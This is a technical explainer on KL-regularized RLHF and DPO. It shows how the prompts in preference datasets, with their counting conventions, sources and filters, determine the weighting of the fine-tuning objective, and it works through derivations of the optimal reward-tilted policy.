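# How the prompts of a preference dataset shape KL-regularized reward fine-tuning

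## What is the KL-regularized objective, and where do its prompts come from?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers start with a model trained on a very large corpus to predict text. They usually train it first on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then collect judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to adjust the model further. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe today as a mix of SFT, direct fitting to the judged pairs, and reinforcement learning.

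Most methods that learn from preferences maximize the same objective, which is a reward for good answers minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, averaged over prompts.

### From comparisons to a reward

A prompt $x$ is the text given to the model, such as a question, an instruction or a conversation so far, and a response $y$ is the text the model produces. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible response, which makes it a policy in reinforcement learning terms.

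A preference dataset is a finite list of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that set the pattern for much later work, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank 4 to 9 responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a single prompt could supply 6 to 36 comparisons.

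To turn comparisons into a score, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the difference in reward fixes the odds of winning:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Because only the difference in rewards matters, adding a prompt offset $f(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, to all the rewards for that prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. The comparisons therefore don't determine the level of the reward, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set an overall level by shifting the scores so that answers written by their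 annotators averaged zero.

The Bradley–Terry assumption about people's preferences fails when those preferences are circular, as when most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore also analyse a more general model in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, which uses win probabilities directly instead of rewards.

The true reward is unknown, so developers fit a reward model to the pairs. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to maximize the probability of the choices in the dataset under the formula above. The resulting model is imprecise, partly because the labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed about 73% of the time, and that a reward model predicted the choices of annotators it had not learned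 from with just under 70% accuracy.

### The objective, term by term

With a reward in hand, the KL-regularized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term inside the brackets is the policy's average reward on prompt $x$. Maximizing this term alone would push the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the symptoms of too much optimization: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but reaches badly wrong answers.

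The second term holds the policy back. It measures the distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed model that is usually the SFT model from which training starts. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The KL divergence equals zero when the two policies answer the prompt with identical probabilities, and it grows fastest when the new policy favours responses that the reference policy almost never gives. Computing it exactly is infeasible because it requires a sum over all possible texts. Training code instead samples a response from the current policy and records the logarithm of the ratio between the current and reference policies' probabilities for it. The expected value of this log ratio is exactly the divergence, but single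 samples can be extreme. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) studies the common practice of clipping the largest values, which steadies training but slightly changes the objective.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which explains RLHF to economists, treats the KL term as an adjustment cost for leaving a baseline. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. A new policy gives the better response a probability of 0.9. Its expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its divergence from the reference is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the new policy scores $0.9 - 0.18 = 0.72$,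 and at $\beta = 2$ it scores only 0.16. The reference policy has zero divergence, so it scores 0.5 in both cases, and the new policy is better only at the smaller $\beta$.

The outer average in $J$ weights the score on each prompt by $\rho$. Suppose the example has a second prompt, $\beta$ is still 0.5, and the new policy gives probability 0.9 to the response worth 0 on that prompt. Its score there is $0.1 - 0.18 = -0.08$. If $\rho$ weights the prompts equally, the new policy has $J \approx 0.32$, below the reference policy's 0.5. If the first prompt has 90% of the weight, the new policy has $J \approx 0.64$ and ranks above the reference policy. The weights alone reverse the ranking of these two policies, though this does not imply that they would also change which policy is best overall.

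In single-turn training, the policy has no influence on those weights, because $\rho$ depends only on how people assembled the prompts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating changes the temperature it will read next. Lambert points out that standard RLHF has no such transitions, because the prompts come from a dataset and a response does not determine the next prompt. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way, with a program that presented a random customer prompt, scored the response and ended the episode. Theorists call this a contextual bandit. Conversations of several turns are an exception, since an answer can affect what the user writes next, and developers can model them as longer episodes.

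### Two routes to a policy

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two most popular ways of pursuing this objective. In the older one, developers first fit a reward model to the preference dataset and then train the policy on its own responses, most famously with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

In each round, PPO samples a batch of prompts, generates a response to each with the current policy, and scores each response using the reward model minus the KL penalty. A separate network, the critic, predicts the policy's expected score. PPO makes a response more probable if its score exceeds the prediction and less probable if it falls short. PPO also limits how much a single batch can change the policy. This limit is relative to the version of the policy that wrote the responses, whereas the KL penalty always compares the policy with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Group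 relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, has no critic and instead compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt.

The prompts in this second stage need no labels because the reward model assigns a score to any text, even if annotators never saw a similar prompt. Developers can therefore choose the prompts for policy training separately from the annotated ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the reward model. It rests on a known formula for the policy that maximizes $J$ when each prompt is free to have its own best answer. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward as $\beta$ times the log ratio of the policy to the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model that last term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can compute from the pairs alone:

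$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one, and $D$ the preference dataset. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the loss on every row is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training makes the winner in some row 1.5 times as probable and the loser half as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1\log 3 \approx 0.11$, and the loss on that row falls to about 0.64.

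This loss averages over the rows of the dataset, so a prompt with 36 comparisons enters 36 times and a prompt that nobody annotated never enters. DPO thus has no separate step at which developers choose prompts for the policy. The guarantee that connects DPO to $J$ is also idealized. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) remarks informally that DPO would need an infinite dataset covering every prompt and response to be sure of reaching the best policy.

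Ivison and colleagues ran PPO and DPO on five preference datasets, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter model and drawing PPO's prompts from the same dataset as DPO's pairs. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks, doing better on coding and safety but worse on truthfulness. Because both methods used the same prompts, the gap reflects differences between the methods, including that PPO also learns from responses it generates during training, while DPO does not. The comparison doesn't show how other prompts would have changed the results.

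### Three prompt distributions under one letter

So far $\rho$ has stood for "the prompts", but an actual project involves at least three prompt distributions, which can differ. Let $\rho_{\text{label}}$ be the distribution of prompts in the annotators' preference data, which the reward model was trained on. Let $\rho_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts over which the policy's objective is averaged during fine-tuning. Let $\rho_{\text{use}}$ be the distribution of prompts that users send to the deployed model.

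InstructGPT shows how the prompts for reward modeling, PPO and later use can differ. The reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts, some submitted by OpenAI's customers and some written by annotators. PPO used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers. For the main evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to training, as an imperfect stand-in for future use. The customer prompts for training came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, and OpenAI left out data from customers who had built the models into products.

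Theoretical papers often use one symbol for all of this. Wu and colleagues write $d_0$ for the distribution of prompts. Each round of their online algorithm draws a prompt from $d_0$ and obtains a preference label for it. The objective also averages over $d_0$, as does the regret, which measures how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. This simplification is reasonable for a proof about how many comparisons an algorithm needs, but it assumes there is no difference between the prompts people annotate and the prompts people send. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) similarly averages the objective over $\mathcal{D}$, "the prompt distribution", although $D$ usually denotes a preference dataset elsewhere.

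Training recipes can also make $\rho_{\text{train}}$ match $\rho_{\text{label}}$ in practice. *TaP* (2025), which introduces a framework for generating preference data automatically, randomly splits each preference dataset in half, fits reward models on one half, and runs PPO and DPO on the other. The halves have the same prompt distribution apart from sampling noise, so $\rho_{\text{train}}$ matches $\rho_{\text{label}}$ and any mismatch with $\rho_{\text{use}}$ affects both. Ivison and colleagues observe that most existing work either reuses the reward model's prompts or uses a generic pool of queries that developers expect from users.

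*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model fitted to a large collection of text and image preferences, followed by reinforcement learning on several groups of prompts. For mathematics and science prompts, a rule that checks the answer replaces the learned reward. Apple also used an algorithm to select prompts, so it chose $\rho_{\text{train}}$ deliberately.

Tang and colleagues separate some of the prompt distributions that Wu and colleagues merge. They distinguish the prompts behind the reward model from the rest, but use a single $\rho$ for both the prompts in the training sample and evaluation. Papers also use different letters for the strength of the KL penalty, and the scale is reversed in the paper by Wu and colleagues, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty.

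| Work | Prompts with preference labels | Prompts in the objective | Prompts for judging the policy | Coefficient on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, online setting | $d_0$ | $d_0$ | $d_0$ | $1/\eta$ |
| Xiong and colleagues, offline setting | $\mathcal{D}_{\text{off}}$ | $d_0$ | $d_0$ | $\eta$ |
| Tang and colleagues | $\rho_{\text{label}}$ | $\rho$ | $\rho$ | $\beta$ |
| Ivison and colleagues | $\mathcal{D}_R$ | $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ | 11 public benchmarks | $\beta$ |

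When developers take their training prompts from a preference dataset, the expectation over $\rho$ in $J$ becomes a weighted sum over a finite list. Dataset builders chose those prompts because they were worth annotating or readily available, so the weights may poorly reflect how often users send similar prompts. How does this choice of $\rho$ change the objective and the policy that maximizes it?

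## What distribution over prompts does a preference dataset define?

A preference dataset is usually a table with one row per comparison. The table doesn't include prompt probabilities, so anyone who averages over it must decide what to count as one unit. That decision sets each prompt's weight in $J$.

### Counting pairs and counting prompts

Suppose a dataset has $N$ rows and $M$ distinct prompts, and prompt $x$ appears in $n(x)$ of the rows. Under pair weighting every row is equally likely, so the induced prompt distribution is

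$$\hat\rho_{\text{pair}}(x) = \frac{n(x)}{N}.$$

Under prompt weighting every distinct prompt is equally likely:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{prompt}}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \quad \text{for each prompt in the dataset.}$$

Both of these are empirical distributions, because they place all the probability on observed items. They are the same only when every prompt has the same number of rows.

In a dataset with two prompts, annotators might rank nine responses to prompt A and four to prompt B. If the developers split each ranking into pairs, prompt A supplies $9 \times 8/2 = 36$ pairs and prompt B supplies $4 \times 3/2 = 6$.

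| Unit counted | Count for A | Count for B | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 36 | 6 | 0.857 | 0.143 |
| Responses | 9 | 4 | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| Prompts | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The middle line applies to datasets that store a rating for each response. A policy that scores 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B averages 0.71 under pair weighting and 0.5 under prompt weighting. A's additional pairs do provide more information about its reward, but they overlap heavily because all 36 come from one ranking of nine responses. Having more information about A's reward also doesn't justify giving more weight to how the policy answers A.

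InstructGPT's rankings varied in length, so some prompts produced more comparison pairs than others. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, since each of a prompt's $K$ responses could enter as many as $K-1$ separate updates. They switched to treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element and dividing the loss by the number of pairs, $K(K-1)/2$, so a batch of 64 contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. Lambert reads the division as a way to stop prompts with more responses from dominating the loss, which amounts to prompt weighting. Ouyang and colleagues justified the change by the overfitting and the saving in computation, so the equal weights seem to be a by-product.

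They dropped ties, but their formula also doesn't specify whether the divisor should still count them. If two of B's six pairs are ties, dividing the sum of the four remaining losses by six gives B two thirds of the weight of a prompt without ties, while dividing by four gives it full weight.

Policy training did not use the number of comparisons. PPO ran for 256,000 episodes and visited each unlabelled prompt about eight times. A developer who instead runs DPO row by row on data like that of A and B gives A six times the weight of B, perhaps without meaning to.

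### What the average can mean

A developer can use the same weighted average $J$ to estimate something about a wider population, to do well on one particular list of prompts, or to pursue a set of priorities.

Theoretical work usually adopts the population reading. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) model a preference dataset as $N$ independent draws from a fixed distribution. They evaluate the policy on a prompt distribution $d_0$, which they assume is known and which may differ from the distribution that the dataset's prompts came from. If the two match, an average over the dataset's prompts estimates the same average over $d_0$, and a developer can use it to make claims about prompts that nobody has written yet. For a fixed policy, the typical error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

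Those claims apply only to prompts produced by the same process. If paid workers wrote the dataset's prompts under certain instructions, the population is the prompts that similar workers would write under similar instructions. The amount of information also depends on whether the prompts are independent. Four prompts from the same conversation carry less information than four from different people. In the extreme case, where each group of four carries no more information than one prompt, 140,000 rows carry only as much as 35,000 independent ones.

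Under the list reading, the prompts in the dataset are the only prompts of interest. For example, suppose a company's support assistant answers exactly 200 approved questions, which customers pick from a menu. The average over those 200 questions is then the quantity of interest, and it has no sampling error from the choice of prompts. The company can conclude that one policy beats another on its menu, but it needs a further argument about how the model generalizes to conclude anything about a 201st question.

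Under the design reading, the weights reflect the priorities of the people who assembled the data. Suppose 31% of a dataset consists of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and a policy scores 0.5 on those and 0.9 on everything else. Its average over the dataset is 0.78. If such attempts make up 1% of what users send, its average in use is about 0.90. The dataset average is a legitimate objective if the developer thinks a harmful answer is far worse than a dull one, but it is a poor estimate of how satisfied the ordinary user will be.

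Under any of these readings, the empirical distribution gives probability zero to almost every prompt a user could write. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a typical vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and even a dataset of a million prompts contains almost none of those that make sense. Changing one word of a listed question produces a different prompt, which has probability zero unless it is also on the list. Two policies that agree on every listed prompt therefore have the same $J$ over that list, however differently they behave on other prompts. The population reading treats the list as evidence about a distribution that covers the missing prompts, but the objective computed during training still includes only the listed ones.

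### How prompts get into a dataset

The plausible reading depends on where the prompts came from. Some datasets record what people typed to a chatbot, some reuse questions people posted to each other, and others combine existing collections.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") consists of dialogues between paid crowdworkers and language models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked the workers either to seek help with any text-based task or to provoke harmful behaviour, which they called red-teaming. At every turn the worker saw two responses, chose one and continued from it. A prompt in this dataset is the whole conversation up to the choice, so each prompt after the first in a conversation begins with the previous one.

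A conversation typically contained about four comparisons, so its opening message begins about four prompts. Because these prompts are all different strings, pair weighting and prompt weighting nearly agree here. Both give an eight-turn conversation twice the weight of a four-turn one. Conversations would get equal weight only if each were counted once.

After the first turn, the prompts also contain responses from the models used during data collection. Workers seeking help continued from the more helpful response, while those red-teaming continued from the more harmful one. Later prompts in red-teaming dialogues therefore often contain harmful assistant responses. A less harmful deployed model would rarely receive such prompts, even if a user opened with the same message.

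The main version of the dataset, which Bai and colleagues call static, had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming. The 31% red-teaming share, used in the example above, reflects how many dialogues of each kind the researchers commissioned. The helpfulness part isn't a sample of ordinary requests either. At one stage, about 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers kept working with those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, and generally discouraged repetition. They suspected that this pushed experienced workers towards more esoteric conversations.

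For policy training, Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from the static dataset and 369,000 written by a large language model that was prompted with about ten good human queries at a time. Nearly three quarters of the training prompts were therefore model-written. They found that the policy learned about as efficiently from either kind, but this is evidence about training speed more than about whether the model-written prompts resemble real requests.

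Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote, so its prompts come from volunteers. They may have a real problem to solve or may only want to find out which model is better. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examines LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations from the site and from a demo of Vicuna, an early open model. It treats the conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe the models, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start of a session. The log covers April to August 2023, so it may not represent the site's current visitors well.

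PRISM has a wider range of participants, with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and covers 21 models (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, 2026). Participants could raise any subject, but the researchers asked them to declare whether they intended the conversation to be unguided, about values or about something controversial. Having to choose among these types probably leads people to bring up contested subjects more often than they would on their own.

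*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares PRISM with Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset in which participants also wrote most of the prompts. PRISM's participants scored responses from 1 to 100, so four responses with different scores produce six pairs. Community Alignment's participants only marked the best of four responses, which produces three pairs and doesn't rank the other three responses. Pooling the datasets with one row per pair would give such a PRISM prompt twice the weight of a Community Alignment prompt, only because PRISM collected scores instead of a single choice.

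In about 2% of cases, Community Alignment participants received a prewritten opening prompt, so that several people would judge answers to the same text. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 conversations, of which 200 start from one of ten shared prompts and the rest all start differently. If each conversation counts once, a prompt's weight depends on how many people judged it, and the shared prompts together have 2% of the weight. If each distinct opening counts once, the number of people doesn't matter, and the shared prompts have about 0.1%.

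The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) consists of Reddit posts and comments, not chatbot conversations. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes its 385,000 comparisons as pairs of comments on questions and instructions from 18 Reddit forums, with subjects from cooking to legal advice. Its makers inferred the preferences from votes, treating a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it had a higher score despite having less time to collect votes.

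One post can therefore enter several times, and its weight depends on the order of its comments, not on how often people ask that question. If three comments posted in sequence end with scores of 5, 10 and 20, the rule yields three pairs. If the scores are 20, 10 and 5, it yields none, and the dataset omits the post unless other comments qualify.

UltraFeedback combines instructions from several existing datasets, with preference judgements from the language model GPT-4. *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper that introduced it, lists 10,000 instructions each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users posted online, and the rest from three other sources. One of these is TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite false answers, all of which were included to cover truthfulness. Of the 63,967 instructions in total, a little under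 a third came from ShareGPT and a little over 1% from TruthfulQA. These proportions result from choosing round numbers and from the sizes of existing collections. Because the mixture does not represent any population of users, only the design reading fits it.

Mixtures remain common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs. About 40,000 came from HelpSteer3, a 2025 dataset with general, scientific, programming and multilingual prompts, and another 10,000 came from its predecessor, HelpSteer2. For further pairs, it used rewritten, off-topic versions of prompts to generate the bad responses.

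Concatenating preference datasets weights each one by its number of rows. Ivison and colleagues list 500,000 rows from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and 6,949 from PRM800k, a dataset of mathematical solutions, so concatenating the two would give StackExchange 72 times the weight. In their comparison of PPO and DPO, they cut the larger datasets to 60,908 rows each to save computation, and such cuts can also change the prompt distribution.

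### What filters remove

After collection, dataset makers usually discard some rows. If prompts of kind $x$ have an initial share $\rho(x)$ and a fraction $q(x)$ of their rows survive the filter, their new share is

$$\rho_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{\rho(x)\,q(x)}{\sum_{x'} \rho(x')\,q(x')}.$$

Suppose half of the collected comparisons are for factual questions and half are for story requests. Annotators usually see which factual answer is right, so 90% of those comparisons are kept. They often like both stories, so only 50% of those comparisons are kept. Factual questions then make up 64% of the dataset, although no one chose to give them more weight.

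Ties are removed most often, because the Bradley–Terry model has only a winner and a loser. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the tied pairs. Annotators could also skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Bai and colleagues filtered more strictly, recording the strength of each preference and keeping only comparisons rated above the weakest option.

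It is reasonable to drop ties when training a reward model, because a tie doesn't show which answer is better. That reason doesn't apply to policy training, where a prompt with two equally mediocre answers may leave much room for improvement. Developers who use PPO can add such prompts back for policy training, but DPO can't train on a prompt whose pairs have all been dropped.

Filters on refusals and offensive content can remove entire kinds of prompts. For example, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses WildChat, a public log of conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. The study excludes conversations in which the chatbot refused immediately or that have adversarial or explicit tags. This is sensible for a study of failures that users don't notice, but a preference dataset built from the same selection would give no weight to many of the prompts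 on which a developer must decide whether the model should refuse.

Filtering can remove much of a dataset. The public version of WildChat-4.8M, an expanded release of WildChat, has 3.20 million conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that the dataset's makers had removed 1.54 million toxic ones, about a third of the total.

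Other filters are meant to make the prompts more varied. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 from each user. After this filtering, the reward model's training prompts averaged about 5 per customer, while its validation prompts, which came from different customers, averaged 28. Heavy users therefore had much more influence on the validation set, even though both sets came from the same collection effort.

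### Preference data beside measured use

The customer prompts for InstructGPT are early evidence of how people use language models. Annotators sorted the reward model's prompts into ten categories. Generation, which includes writing stories and advertisements, made up 45.6%, open question answering 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%. Classification and question answering together made up about 18%, but they dominated the public research datasets of the time because automatic metrics can easily score them. FLAN, a compilation of such tasks, later became one of UltraFeedback's sources.

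The percentages describe Playground prompts from the early 2020s, after the removal of near-duplicates, so they can't stand in for what people ask today.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections, including two preference datasets (HH-RLHF and a 2025 release of 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes), LMSYS-Chat-1M, and two releases of WildChat. They deleted telltale markers such as placeholders for names, then trained a simple classifier to guess each conversation's source from the user's messages alone. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

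HH-RLHF was the easiest dataset to identify. The classifier recognized 86% of its conversations, but only 26% of those in the larger WildChat release, which it often confused with the smaller release. The Arena votes were harder to distinguish, since the classifier assigned 21.8% of all conversations to them when their true share was 14.3%. Arena prompts therefore seem to overlap more with ordinary chatbot use than HH-RLHF's crowdworker dialogues do. The overlap is limited even within one platform, as a classifier that only had to separate the 2025 Arena votes from LMSYS-Chat-1M was right 77.4% of the time.

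Adjusting the mix of topics may not fix the mismatch, because two sets of prompts can match on topic and other categories and still differ in ways that a model can detect. Suh and Chang selected subsets of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with the same proportions of topics, purposes, kinds of follow-up and conversation lengths. This matching lowered a model's accuracy in telling the two apart only from 78.7% to 74.9%, where chance is 50%.

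This evidence shows that the distributions differ, but not that the differences matter for $J$. A classifier can separate prompts by phrasing that doesn't affect which answer is best. WildChat is also an imperfect measure of use, since it records people who found a free service on a website for developers and agreed to share their conversations. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so its prompts may differ partly because of their age.

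*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorts conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into 24 topics from an OpenAI list and checks its results against OpenAI's published shares. InstructGPT's ten categories don't map onto that list, because "generation" cuts across many topics. The study's labels are also uncertain. When its classifier marked a conversation as expressing feelings or thoughts rather than asking for something, it was correct only 35% of the time.

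People also change what they use a model for. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that participants first used ChatGPT for a narrow range of purposes and later brought it more sensitive subjects, including their mental health. A fixed dataset that once matched $\rho_{\text{use}}$ can therefore stop matching it.

The distribution of prompts in measured use, like that in a preference dataset, depends on the unit counted. In the Australian part of WildChat, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns and translation conversations 1.35. If people started equally many conversations of each kind, tutoring would account for half the conversations and 70% of the turns. Turns match $\rho_{\text{use}}$ better because the deployed model has to respond at every turn.

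Repetition has an even larger effect. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* filtered about a million English conversations from WildChat-4.8M for recurring stretches of text and kept only 24%. Many users had evidently sent nearly the same request. A preference dataset built from the remaining conversations would show the variety of what people ask but greatly underweight the requests they make most often.

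## Would the prompt distribution matter if each prompt could be handled separately?

A tabular policy stores separate response probabilities for every prompt, as in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each response. Changing its answers to one prompt therefore has no effect on its answers to any other. If the policy is tabular and the reward and $\beta$ are fixed, the size of a prompt's weight in $\rho$ doesn't affect which policy is best, unless the weight is zero.

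### The best policy for one prompt

Let $J_x(\pi)$ be a policy's score on a single prompt $x$, which is the quantity that $J$ averages:

$$J_x(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derive the maximizer by moving the reward inside the logarithm. Since $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$,

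$$J_x(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that its sum over all responses is $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z(x)$ turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back in gives

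$$J_x(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the single best policy for this prompt, and its score is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

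*EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and uses the strict concavity of $J_x$ to prove that the best policy is unique. Strict concavity means that a mixture of two different policies scores higher than the average of their scores, so two different policies can't both be best.

In the earlier example, one response was worth 1 and the other 0, the reference policy gave each a probability of one half, and $\beta = 0.5$. The formula multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to 0.881 and gives a score of 0.717. The policy that gave it a probability of 0.9 scored 0.716, because its larger KL penalty slightly outweighed its higher expected reward. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) makes the general point that the distance from $\pi^*$ measures the shortfall in the regularized objective, not in expected reward alone.

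The best policy can produce exactly the responses that the reference policy can. Giving positive probability to a response that the reference cannot produce would make the KL divergence infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that dropping a response the reference can produce is never best. Restoring it with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ changes the expected reward by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, but improves the KL term by roughly $\beta\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is larger once $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

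Language models give almost every text some positive probability, so in practice what matters is how rare a response is. Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of one in a million, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other response. The best policy gives that response a probability of about 2% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% at $\beta = 0.05$.

Like the KL divergence, $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute exactly, but we can sometimes estimate what the best policy would achieve. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) did this for a 124-million-parameter model, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training episodes, PPO's reward was still clearly below this estimate at the same KL divergence, though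 longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes the result of complete optimization, and an actual run may stop well short of it.

### Adding up the prompts

Averaging the result for one prompt over $\rho$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \rho(x)\Big[\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

A tabular policy can use $\pi^*$ on every prompt, which makes all the KL divergences zero. Changing a prompt's weight changes how much a given shortfall on that prompt lowers the overall objective, but $\pi^*$ remains the best distribution for that prompt at any positive weight. Prompt distributions with the same support (the set of prompts with positive probability) therefore have the same best policy on that support. A policy that used $\pi^*$ on every possible prompt would be best under every $\rho$.

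In the earlier example with two prompts, changing the weights reversed the ranking of a new policy and the reference, but the best policy is the same under both weightings. It gives the better response a probability of 0.881 on each prompt and scores 0.717 on each. The new policy scores 0.001 lower than that on the first prompt and 0.801 lower on the second, so it looks nearly optimal when the first prompt has most of the weight.

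By the same reasoning, if prompt A has 36 pairs and prompt B has 6, pair weighting and prompt weighting lead to the same tabular policy, given the same reward. A similar result holds for DPO, which has no separate reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the loss DPO would have if the labels followed the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly. Minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the sum of the differences between the true preference probabilities and those the policy implies, each weighted by its number of comparisons. If some available policy implies exactly the true probabilities, every difference is zero, so that policy minimizes the loss whatever the weights are.

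Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so the weights on the prompts can change the best policy, as the next section explains.

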